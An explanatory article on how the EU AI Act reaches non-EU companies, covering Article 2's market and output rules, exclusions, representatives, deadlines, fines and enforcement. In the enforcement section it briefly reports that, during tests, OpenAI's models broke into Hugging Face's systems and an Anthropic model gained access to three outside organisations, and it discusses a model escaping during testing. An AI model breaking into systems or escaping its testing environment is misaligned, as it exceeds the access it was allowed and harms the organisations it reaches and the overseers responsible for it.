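# Does the EU AI Act apply only to European companies?

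## What is the EU AI Act, and why do people think it binds only European companies?

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It can apply to companies based anywhere, despite a recurring claim that it binds only those based in the EU. Whether it applies depends on where a company offers its AI or where someone uses what the AI produces, so the company's nationality does not settle the question. A Toronto firm that sells CV-screening software to employers in Rotterdam falls under the Act, but it normally would not if it sold the software only to Canadian employers hiring in Canada. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for safety and health at work, says the Act applies to those who market AI systems in the EU, put them into service there or use them there, whether they are established in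 the EU or outside it.

### The law in outline

An EU regulation applies directly in all 27 member states, without a vote in any national parliament. A directive, the EU's other main kind of law, sets a goal, and each state writes its own rules for reaching it. When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, regulators elsewhere were mostly publishing ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, as the legal scholar Smuha noted in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*.

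What a company must do under the Act depends mostly on how risky its system is. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* set out four tiers:

- Some practices are illegal outright. An employer may not use AI to detect its workers' emotions, for example, except for medical or safety reasons. In July 2026 the EU added AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material, where that is the purpose or where the provider has left out reasonable safeguards. It did so in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.
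- High-risk systems are legal but carry the most detailed requirements, among them risk management, logging, data quality and human oversight. Software that screens job applicants is one.
- Certain systems carry a duty of transparency. The provider of a chatbot has to make sure people know they are not talking to a human.
- Everything else, a spam filter for instance, has no requirements attached to it. The estimate at the time of the original proposal was that 85% of AI systems would land here.

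Even the last tier carries a duty. Under the amended text in the Official Journal of the European Union, every provider and deployer of an AI system must take some measures to support its staff's AI literacy, though it need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Under the Act, a model becomes part of an AI system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) lists the requirements for developers of general-purpose models: technical documentation, usage information for developers who build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Only the last two apply to free open-source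 models, unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models, whose providers have further duties. The best-known makers of general-purpose models, including OpenAI and Google, are American, so a law confined to European companies would have missed most of the industry that these rules describe.

Four definitions largely determine whom the Act covers, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the official wording. A provider is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and offers it under their own name, paid or free. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under their own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. In the example above, the Toronto firm is the provider and the Rotterdam employer is the deployer. Placing on the market means making a system or model available in the EU for the first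 time in the course of a commercial activity, which can include releasing a free app. Putting into service means supplying a system for first use in the EU, either to a deployer or for one's own use. A company that builds a tool and runs it only inside its Dublin branch has therefore put it into service, even if it sells nothing.

Nationality appears in none of the four, but it is part of the definition of an importer, who is someone in the EU placing on the market a system that bears the name of a person or company from a non-EU country. The drafters therefore clearly had foreign AI in mind. That definition alone doesn't settle whether the duties fall on the importer or the foreign maker, but Article 2 covers providers that offer AI in the EU wherever they are established (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*, as amended).

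The EU has long applied its product rules to foreign firms. RTR, Austria's regulator for broadcasting and telecommunications, explains that the legislators took many of the Act's roles, as well as its market terms, from EU product law, such as the Product Safety Regulation and the Medical Devices Regulation. A pacemaker has to meet EU requirements before it goes on sale in the EU, no matter who made it or where. The Act's coverage of foreign firms will therefore surprise someone who thinks of it as a set of rules for how European companies should behave, but not someone who thinks of it as product law.

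### Why the belief is plausible

It is natural to assume that the EU AI Act binds only European companies, because laws usually apply only within the borders of the place that made them. A company in Texas, for example, does not ordinarily worry about Portuguese employment law. The Act's name reinforces this assumption, as does the habit of calling it "Europe's AI law". That phrase correctly identifies who made the law, but people can easily take it to mean that only Europeans must obey it.

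A software company can have thousands of customers in Germany with no office, employee or server there, and nothing visible changes when it gets its first European customer. People tend to think of a business as being "in" a country only when it has premises there. Pregasen (2026), in *U.S. Companies Face EU AI Act's Possible August 2026 Compliance Deadline*, a note for the American law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a company needs neither a European office nor European employees to come under the Act. Her example is an online learning platform that uses an AI model and has users in the EU, some of whom may have come through a reseller.

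Official guidance has not helped as much as it could. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) examines what the Act means for organisations in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt, and finds that existing guidance is written mainly from the EU's side. The guidance goes through the legal categories one by one, and some of the compliance material seems to assume that readers already know which of their systems count as AI and can get the documents needed to classify them. This is more likely in a multinational than in a small lender or a local subsidiary. Okoro and Radeljić want the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to publish guidance specifically for countries outside the EU. Their paper is a desk study of laws and documents, so it identifies a gap in the guidance but does not measure what managers in Lagos or Cairo believe.

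Okoro and Radeljić also distinguish between being subject to the Act and being asked about it by a customer, which explains much of the confusion. A company outside the EU often first encounters the Act in a European customer's procurement questionnaire, warranty or audit clause. The customer may need the information for its own compliance, and signing such a clause does not by itself put the supplier under the Act. A supplier who has seen the Act only in this form could reasonably conclude that it applies only to the customer, and sometimes that is correct. An African bank that runs a fraud detector only for its own purposes is in a different position from a firm whose credit scores a European lender relies on, even if both receive the same questionnaire.

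Finally, someone who wrongly believes that the Act cannot apply to non-European companies may go years without discovering the mistake, because the belief often leads to the right conclusion. A business with no customers or users in Europe usually has no obligations under the Act, and most AI systems are in the tier without specific requirements anyway.

### The claim in circulation

In July 2026, Euronews published a close version of the claim that the Act binds only European companies. Hajdari opened *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules from Washington to Tokyo* by writing that nearly half the companies citing the Act in their governance disclosures "have no legal obligation to follow it". Her source, a Thomson Reuters Foundation study, found only that nearly half of those companies have their headquarters outside the EU. The location of a company's headquarters does not show whether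 it has duties under the Act, and many of these companies surely do, since Hajdari describes the North American ones as largely technology and healthcare firms with a significant EU market presence. Later in the article, she writes that non-EU firms "face the same binding obligations", which is much closer to the truth. Evidently, even someone who knows the right rule can easily mistake "not based in the EU" for "not bound".

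It is also avoidable. An outside contributor used the same finding in The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, described the companies simply as headquartered outside the EU, and then explained that the Act covers providers in third countries.

The Euronews article's use of the word "voluntary" is also confusing. Hajdari reports that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have voluntarily aligned with elements of the EU's code of practice on AI. The code is voluntary and is one way for providers of general-purpose models to comply with the Act, but as Okoro and Radeljić point out, it does not replace the Act. A reader who learns that American firms chose to sign up may well infer that the Act's duties are optional too.

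A less direct version of the claim is that a company can escape the Act by moving abroad. Burges Salmon, a British law firm, reported on a survey in which 16% of AI start-ups said they would consider giving up AI development or relocating outside the EU, and added that the Act is not limited to organisations located there. The survey combined the two options in one answer, so it is unclear how many start-ups were considering relocation. Moving would achieve little for a start-up unless it also gave up its European customers.

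Another version of this belief is that the Act concerns only users in Europe. It appears on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, where Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found model owners passing responsibility to the people who download their models. Under one owner's notice, users in the EU acknowledge that their use of the model is subject to EU rules, including the Act. Their use may be subject to those rules, but the notice does not remove any duties the owner has as a provider.

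Large American companies know they are exposed to the Act. Bloomberg Government's *From Meta to Airbnb, Companies Flag Risks Dealing With EU AI Act* (2025) counted Meta, Adobe and at least 70 other listed US companies that had named it as a business risk in their 10-K filings, the annual reports they submit to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The consulting firm Gartner wrote that compliance "may impose significant costs on our business". Roblox, which makes video games, warned that it might have to alter or restrict the use of AI in its products, and cited the maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

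These filings are good evidence that the companies' lawyers think the Act reaches beyond Europe, since they would hardly warn American shareholders about fines under it otherwise. The filings are weak evidence on other points. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves against claims of securities fraud, and they read one another's reports, so a risk can spread from filing to filing without much thought. Not every warning assumes that the Act binds the company directly, either. Airbnb wrote about its ability to "use, procure and commercialize" AI tools, and its procurement could suffer merely because a supplier is bound. The political complaint in Washington also assumes that the Act reaches American firms. The contributor to The Brussels Times describes how Brussels came to be seen there as a hostile regulator targeting them. All of this concerns companies with large legal departments,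 and a ten-person firm with a few European subscribers may know nothing about it.

No survey appears to have asked companies or the public whether the Act binds firms outside the EU, so we do not know how common the belief is. KVK, the Dutch chamber of commerce, found in *SMEs are aware of the possible impact, but do not act* that half of Dutch entrepreneurs do not know the law and only 7% are well informed, but this survey measured awareness among people inside the EU. Williams (2025), in *UK firms overconfident on EU AI Act as fines mount*, reported that 89% of British business leaders think their organisations are ready for the Act, against 82% in Germany and 68% in France. The British figure does not show whether leaders outside the EU believe the Act binds them, because a manager who thought it did not concern British firms could also have answered "ready". Conga, which sells contract-management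 software, sponsored the survey.

The evidence from Hugging Face is also inconclusive. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than 4.2 million repository cards, the pages on which owners describe their models, datasets and applications, and found 1,394 that mention the Act. Only nine claim that all or part of the Act does not apply. The researchers report technical reasons for these claims, such as that the model is not general-purpose or that no authority exists to certify it, and none concerns location. This does not show that few developers think the Act binds only European companies, because developers who thought it did not apply to them would have no reason to mention it, and more than 99.9% of the cards do not.

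Specially Appointed Associate Professor Kudo, a specialist in Japan, told an audience that people widely know through the media that the Act also affects Japanese companies (University of Tokyo, 2025). This is one expert's impression, given at an event for people already interested in the subject. By contrast, Captain Compliance's *EU AI Act Compliance for U.S. Companies* opens by predicting that many American companies "will assume it only applies to European companies". Captain Compliance sells compliance services and profits from this warning even if few companies make the mistake, so its prediction doesn't show how common the mistake is.

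Other sources make the opposite error, treating any European user or reader as enough to bring a company under the whole Act. PYMNTS's *Not Just for Big Tech* says the Act covers every company whose AI systems or outputs are "accessible by EU citizens", and the *EU AI Fact Sheet* from Callaghan Innovation, a New Zealand government agency, says it covers anyone using AI "in a way that impacts Europeans". Both phrases are looser than the tests in Article 2, which do not mention citizenship.

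## Which companies outside the EU does the Act cover?

Article 2 lists who the Act applies to, and most of the foreign companies it covers fall under two entries. Article 2(1)(a), the market rule, covers providers that offer AI in the EU, wherever they are based. Article 2(1)(c), the output rule, covers providers and deployers outside the EU when someone uses their AI system's output in the EU. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI left both entries unchanged. The marked-up text on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows changes to Article 2 only in the paragraphs on data protection law and on products with their own EU safety rules.

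The list also includes deployers located in the EU, whoever owns them, as well as importers, distributors, manufacturers that sell an AI system with their product under their own name, and the representatives that some foreign providers have to appoint in the EU. The last entry is "affected persons" located in the EU. Bartylla argues in *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It* that this entry does not bring a company under the Act merely because its system affects someone in the EU. The European Parliament introduced the entry, and its version applied only where the system was already on the EU market or in service there. The final wording is different, but Bartylla finds no evidence that the policy changed. Unlike the market and output rules, the entry does not mention companies in third countries.

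### Offering AI in the EU

Under the market rule, the Act covers a provider that places an AI system on the EU market or puts one into service in the EU, even free of charge. The method of delivery does not matter, according to the European Commission's guidance on banned AI practices. The law firm Freshfields summarises the guidance as covering online access, cloud services, downloads, physical copies and AI built into a physical product.

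The system must be on the EU market, though, which is narrower than being reachable from Europe. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, cites the Blue Guide, the Commission's general manual on EU product rules, under which a supply counts only when the product is intended for end use on the EU market. Pistillo adds that it remains unclear how regulators and courts will apply this phrase to AI. A chatbot that accepts French customers clearly qualifies, but a tax assistant built for residents of Korea is much less likely to, even if a student in Lyon opens it.

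The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give more detailed guidance on general-purpose models. As a rough criterion, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A developer places such a model on the market by making it available in the EU for the first time through an API (a connection that lets other software call the model), a download from a public repository, a cloud service, a chatbot on a website or a mobile app. A developer that uploads its model to a repository hosted by another company is still the provider.

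The guidelines also cover developers that have no direct dealings with the EU. Suppose a Californian developer licenses its model to a software firm in Singapore, which builds it into an accounting assistant sold in Italy. In the Commission's view, the model is on the EU market as soon as the assistant is, and the Californian developer is the model's provider. The developer can avoid this by excluding, "in a clear and unequivocal way", the model's distribution and use in the EU, including its use inside other firms' products meant for the EU. The Singapore firm then becomes the provider of both the model and the assistant. Either way, some company has a provider's duties for every general-purpose model that reaches the EU inside a product, as the Commission intended.

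These guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The exception for developers that exclude EU use does not appear in Article 2, so the Court could reject it. But the guidelines still matter to foreign developers, because the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models and has announced that it will base its enforcement on them.

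### When only the output reaches the EU

The output rule can apply to a company with no sales, customers or office in the EU. The European Commission's *Recital 22* page explains why. Recitals precede the Act's articles and help courts interpret them. This one describes an EU company that contracts work out to an operator outside the EU, where an AI system does something that would count as high-risk. The operator receives data from the EU, processes them with the system and sends back the result. Nobody has placed the system on the EU market, put it into service in the EU or used it there. If the Act contained only the market rule, a Spanish bank could have its loan applicants scored abroad by a system that met none of the Act's requirements. According to the recital, the output rule is meant to prevent this kind of circumvention and to protect people in the EU.

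Bartylla calls this "AI-outsourcing" and proposes asking whether the foreign operator would have placed a system on the EU market if it had supplied the system itself instead of the results. The place where the output is used is harder to determine when a foreign company uses the system for its own purposes, as when a headquarters abroad assesses applicants for a job in the EU. Bartylla suggests looking first at whether the system controls a physical place. If it does, the output is used there, so the output rule would not cover software that cools a server farm outside the EU, even if Europeans depend on the servers. Where another EU law already deals with similar risks, as discrimination law does for hiring, that law's geographical limits should decide. The affected person's location would matter only in the remaining cases. This scholarly proposal is not legally binding, but it would make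 the rule more predictable than asking in every case whether someone in Europe felt an effect.

The Act's wording is inconsistent. Article 2 applies where the output "is used" in the Union, while Recital 22 limits the rule to output that is "intended to be used" there. Read literally, Article 2 requires only actual use. *The EU AI Act*, a 2026 briefing from the British law firm Slaughter and May, gives the example of a single piece of AI-generated content made in India and shared on social media in the EU, which could bring the original provider under the Act. The literal reading has support because articles are operative rules and recitals are not. The Parliament had also proposed an intention requirement as an operative provision, but negotiators moved it to the recital.

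Other lawyers treat the recital's version as the rule. Freshfields tells businesses in Asia that the Act applies where the output "is intended to be used in the EU", and the American firm Faegre Drinker uses similar wording. This reading better fits the aim of preventing circumvention, which is usually deliberate. It also spares providers from liability for copies they could not have known about. The negotiating history is inconclusive, because the negotiators could have moved the intent requirement to a recital to drop it or because they still wanted courts to read it into the article.

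Even if intention is necessary, it is unclear whose intention counts. Bartylla points out that a provider generally does not care where the output goes, so the intention would have to be the deployer's or user's. Bartylla thinks it should be enough for that person to know that the output is being used in the EU. The two readings would then rarely lead to different results. But the provider would bear most of the consequences of someone else's decision, which Bartylla considers disproportionate if the provider has done everything reasonable to prevent use in the EU, for example by building warnings into the system.

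No official test for "used" covers the whole Act, and Okoro and Radeljić list its meaning among the questions that still need interpretation. In July 2026, the European Commission published a partial test in its non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*. The guidelines concern only the duties in Article 50, such as disclosing that a chatbot is AI and labelling deepfakes. For a foreign provider whose system is not on the EU market, the Commission says that "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use" should not by itself trigger these duties. The duties apply to a foreign deployer if it foresees that people will circulate and use the output in the EU, but not if the content arrives through channels it could not foresee or control. Posting a deepfake on the open internet is enough for them to apply.

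Foreseeability falls between the two readings because it requires more than actual use but less than intention. If the Commission took the same approach to the rest of the Act, much of the uncertainty would disappear, but it has not said that it will. It also left national authorities free to treat a foreign system's output as non-compliant even where the provider has no duties. Slaughter and May ask how a provider could prove that a use was unauthorised, and doubt that its terms of service would be enough. They cite the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), in which the Commission says that a clause excluding high-risk uses does not help a provider whose marketing promotes them. That passage is about risk, not geography, but the same reasoning would probably apply to a company that bans European use in its terms while advertising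 to Europeans.

It is unclear whether the Act still applies when a person reviews an AI system's output before sending it to the EU. Suppose an analyst in Mumbai reads an AI system's ranking of job applicants, swaps two names and sends the list to an employer in Germany as her own. Her firm could argue that the employer received a human judgement and not the output of an AI system. Neither Article 2 nor Recital 22 deals with this. The best argument against the firm is that a quick human sign-off would otherwise be an easy way around a rule meant to stop circumvention. The European Commission has said that a chatbot provider cannot avoid disclosure merely because a human could step in, although replies that a person has properly reviewed and sent are exempt. According to a summary of the draft high-risk guidelines on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, human involvement does not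 change whether a system is high-risk. Neither statement is about the output rule, but together they suggest that a firm whose analyst assesses each applicant herself has a far better case than one whose analyst forwards the list.

The Act's coverage of systems that a company keeps for itself is also unsettled. The Act clearly covers a tool that a company builds and runs in its own EU branch, because this counts as putting it into service. Pistillo examines a harder case, in which an AI developer runs a highly capable system outside the EU to speed up its own research and shares the results with staff in the EU, who use them. Pistillo argues that the output rule could apply, since neither the Act's definition of an AI system nor its description of outputs excludes internal systems. But unlike California's law on frontier AI, the Act does not expressly cover internal use, and the developer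 might rely on the exclusions for research and development. Pistillo treats the question as open but thinks that the research exclusion protects only systems built and used solely for scientific research, so it would not protect an internal tool for a company's legal department.

Bartylla notes that the output rule mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models. For example, a developer might supply only a model to a Brazilian company, whose own system then uses it to produce a report for a client in Portugal. The output rule therefore would not cover the developer for supplying the model. If the Brazilian company sold its system in Portugal, the developer would count as a provider under the market rule, according to the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, unless the developer had clearly excluded EU use.

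### What the Act leaves out

Even a company that meets one of these tests may be outside the Act because of what its AI is for. Article 2 contains several exclusions:

- The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This includes a foreign system that is not on the EU market and whose output serves only those purposes in the EU. An image-recognition tool sold to both armies and farmers does not qualify.
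- AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research is outside the Act, along with its output. Researchers studying whether people can tell a talking AI from a human need not disclose which is which, but they lose the exclusion if they also put the system to another use.
- Research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service are excluded, except for testing in real-world conditions.
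- People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes have no duties as deployers. Someone who makes a deepfake for a family Christmas card does not have to label it, but the image tool's provider still has to mark it in a machine-readable way.
- AI systems under free and open-source licences are excluded unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's bans or transparency rules. A free open-source chatbot therefore still has to disclose that it is AI.
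- Public authorities in third countries and international organisations are outside the Act when they use AI in law-enforcement or judicial cooperation with the EU or its member states, provided that they adequately protect fundamental rights. They have no general exemption for other work.

Only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in certain products, because the main requirements are to come from the rules for those products. Machinery has been one of these products since the 2026 amendments.

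A company can fall under Article 2 and still have almost no duties, since most AI systems are in the lowest risk tier. For example, a Vancouver firm that sells Belgian supermarkets a tool for forecasting bread sales is covered as a provider because it places the tool on the EU market, but its only duty is the general one on AI literacy.

### Six cases

| Case | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A US company opens its chatbot to users in France | Market rule, Article 2(1)(a) | Covered. The company is a provider and must make sure that users know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. |
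| An Indian firm uses AI to rank job applicants for a German employer | Output rule, Article 2(1)(c) | Covered, and the use is high-risk. |
| A US company's Dublin office uses an American AI tool | Deployers in the EU, Article 2(1)(b) | Covered as a deployer. The tool's maker is also covered if it offers the tool in the EU. |
| A Canadian bank scores only Canadian borrowers, for its own lending in Canada | None | Not covered. |
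| A Spaniard happens to read an AI-written report from Brazil | Possibly the output rule | Disputed. |
| An EU developer sells its AI system only outside the EU | None | Not covered for that system, unless the developer also uses it in the EU. |

The Indian firm is close to the example in Recital 22, so the Act covers it on either reading of "used". Its high-risk duties, which the EU postponed, begin on 2 December 2027. If the firm gave the German employer a login to the system instead of a finished ranking, the market rule would apply regardless of what "used" means.

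The Canadian bank is outside the Act because it uses the scores in Canada, not because its borrowers are Canadian citizens. If a borrower moved to Lisbon and applied from there, the case would be less clear. Under Bartylla's approach, the bank would probably still be outside the Act, because EU banking law does not cover relationships that only the customer initiated.

Whether the Act applies to the Brazilian report is disputed because it depends on how one reads the Act and how the report reached Spain. If the report was for clients in São Paulo and one of them forwarded it, nobody intended or foresaw its use in the EU, and only the literal reading would bring the Brazilian company under the Act. Even under that reading, someone who only skims a report has arguably not used it. The case is less clear if the report was on a public website, because the Commission treats posting a deepfake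 on the open internet as foreseeing its use in the EU but does not say whether this also applies to text. The answer may make little difference, since the labelling duty for AI-written text covers only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and it does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

A company based in the EU does not fall under the Act for that reason alone. The market rule covers a developer only if it places the system on the market or puts it into service "in the Union", so it does not reach an EU developer that does neither. The rule for deployers in the EU applies only if the developer uses the system there itself, and its development work before release falls under the exclusion for pre-market activity. The output rule covers only providers and deployers in countries outside the EU. If a customer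 in Brazil sent the system's output to Portugal for use there, the rule would cover the customer but, on its wording, not the EU developer. An American developer that had sold the same system to that customer could fall under the Act.

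## What must a foreign company do, and can the EU enforce it?

A foreign company covered by the Act has the same duties as a European company in the same role. Some foreign providers must also appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU that carries out certain duties for them and deals with regulators.

### The authorised representative

Providers outside the EU need a representative there only if they provide high-risk systems (Article 22) or general-purpose models (Article 54), though compliance guides sometimes say that all of them do. Article 54 exempts free open-source models whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), unless the model poses systemic risk. Deployers never need a representative, and neither does the Vancouver firm that forecasts bread sales or a company that builds an ordinary chatbot on someone else's model. The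 Toronto firm that sells CV-screening software will need one from December 2027, when the high-risk rules begin.

The representative can be any person or company in the EU that has accepted a written mandate from the provider, according to the definition in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A provider can therefore appoint its own subsidiary in Dublin, for example, but the subsidiary must first accept a written mandate.

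For a high-risk system, the representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation, carried out the required conformity assessment and signed a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements. It keeps copies for ten years after the system goes on the market and gives them to national authorities on reasoned request. The representative for a general-purpose model keeps the model's technical documentation for the same period and deals mainly with the AI Office. In both cases, regulators may write to the representative as well as, or instead of, the provider.

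A representative that has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act must end the mandate and tell the regulator why, even though the provider pays it. National authorities can fine a high-risk provider's representative for neglecting its own duties, but the Act does not make the representative pay the provider's fines.

It is doubtful whether Article 22 applies to a provider covered only by the output rule. The article requires a provider to appoint an authorised representative before making its high-risk system available on the EU market, which the Act defines as supplying the system for distribution or use there. A provider covered only by the output rule does not do that. The Indian firm that ranks applicants for a German employer, for example, supplies only the ranking. Read literally, Article 22 does not require the firm to appoint a representative.

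Recital 82 supports the opposite reading, because it calls for someone in the EU to be able to give authorities the necessary information "under all circumstances". Regulators would struggle to contact a firm with no product and no office in the EU. But the same recital ties the appointment of a representative to making systems available in the Union, so it does not clearly extend the duty. The literal reading is probably right, especially since a company should not be penalized for breaching a duty that the article does not state. The firm would still have its other high-risk duties, and it could appoint a representative voluntarily if its German customer wanted one.

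### What applies in December 2026

Most of the rules that matter to foreign AI developers already apply, but the high-risk rules do not yet. The dates below come from the European Commission's timeline and its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions and the duty on AI literacy |
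| 2 August 2025 | The rules for general-purpose models, including Article 54 |
| 2 August 2026 | The transparency rules, and the AI Office's powers over model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | The new prohibitions on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | The model rules for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
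| 2 August 2028 | The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

Providers of generative systems already on the market in August 2026 had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). That grace period is now over. Older models have a longer one, but it is little help to a developer that releases a new model every few months, because each new model has to comply from the start.

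The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up the bodies that would check compliance, according to the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union. The delay also covers Article 22, which requires foreign providers of high-risk AI to appoint a representative. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the date for Article 27, which is in the same section of the Act and requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights. A foreign provider of hiring software therefore has until then to appoint its representative, and a provider whose AI is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product has until August 2028. For some of those products, a new paragraph in Article 2 allows the Commission to limit several high-risk obligations, including Article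 22, where the product's own EU safety law protects people at least as well.

Articles and papers from 2026 may still give August 2026 as the start of the high-risk rules, particularly those finished before July. Even the European Commission's answers to common questions use a cut-off date that seems to be left over from the old timetable. They exempt most high-risk systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026, unless the provider significantly modifies them.

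### The maximum fines

Article 99 sets the fines for AI systems. For a prohibited practice, the maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, including those of the transparency rules, it is €15 million or 3%. For giving authorities false or misleading information, it is €7.5 million or 1%. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3%, again whichever is higher.

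If a large American company with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion sells a prohibited emotion-detection tool to employers in Spain, the maximum fine is 7% of its turnover, or €140 million, because that is higher than the alternative limit of €35 million. The maximum would be the same if the company earned only €50 million of its turnover in the EU. For small and medium-sized companies, Article 99 uses the lower of the two amounts, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million would face a fine of at most €700,000 for the same tool.

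These fines are maximums, and authorities have to consider how serious the breach was and what the company did about it. But a fine based on worldwide turnover can exceed everything a company earns in Europe, in which case the company might leave the EU rather than pay.

### Enforcement so far

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, get access to the models to evaluate them, require corrective measures and impose fines, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes.

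According to the European Commission, the AI Office also supervises AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems. OpenAI would answer to the AI Office for ChatGPT, while the Toronto firm would normally answer to a Dutch authority for its CV-screening software. The Commission has acknowledged that enforcement will depend on member states appointing these authorities and giving them enough resources.

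The Commission sent its first information requests in the last week of August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, access for outside evaluators and how they monitor their models after release. It sent separate questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions. Virkkunen did not name any recipients. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine.

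Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, which is consistent with Virkkunen's account. Mätzler infers from the requests that the AI Office expects foreign providers to have appointed a representative by now. Article 54 requires this, but Mätzler has a commercial interest in stressing it because he founded Prighter, a firm that acts as a representative for model providers.

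The Commission sent more requests in October, this time to OpenAI and Anthropic, which is why some reports date the earlier ones to that month. During tests in the summer, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. According to a report that Uuk summarises, the Commission asked how many such incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

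The Commission has not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission could do so in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. So far, it has used its power to question American companies but has not fined one under the Act.

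The two companies' best defence may be Article 2's exclusion for research and testing before release, which has nothing to do with where they are based. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during such testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission lost on this point, the loss would weaken the Act's coverage of unreleased models, but it would not show that American companies are outside the Act.

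Limited staffing may also hinder enforcement. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more, subject to the 2027 EU budget. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly different figure for the evaluation unit. By any of these counts, the group is small for supervising companies with thousands of engineers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people work on supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

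The AI Office can make up for some of this by getting information from others. It has opened a complaint tool, a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. A whistleblower in San Francisco, for example, may know things that a document request would not uncover.

### What if the company has no office in the EU?

The Act applies to foreign companies on paper, but one could doubt that this matters when a company has no office, staff or bank account in the EU. The regulator would need to know whom to fine and how to collect the money.

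Clearview AI is the best example for anyone who doubts that the EU can enforce its laws against foreign companies. This American company copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet and built a search engine that police can use to identify people. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022 under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied with its order, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no place of business or customers in the EU, and called the Dutch decision unenforceable.

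There is no public sign that Clearview has paid any of these fines, which total more than €95 million. In October 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers in Austria, saying that EU authorities had found no way to enforce their fines and bans. American courts generally do not enforce other countries' fines, so a regulator that finds nothing to seize in Europe has few options. The Dutch authority said it would look into holding Clearview's directors personally responsible, which could at least make it risky for them to travel to Europe.

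Fines are hard to enforce against a company like Clearview, which could ignore them because, by its own account, it had no European business to lose. But regulators can also act against such a company's customers. In 2021, Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police for using Clearview unlawfully, and it didn't need Clearview's cooperation.

A company that wants European users is in a much weaker position. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI, which had no office in the EU at the time, to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, gave users more information and more control over their data, and restored the service about four weeks later. The authority had not yet fined it. This was also a GDPR case, but it shows that access to users can matter more to a foreign company than a fine.

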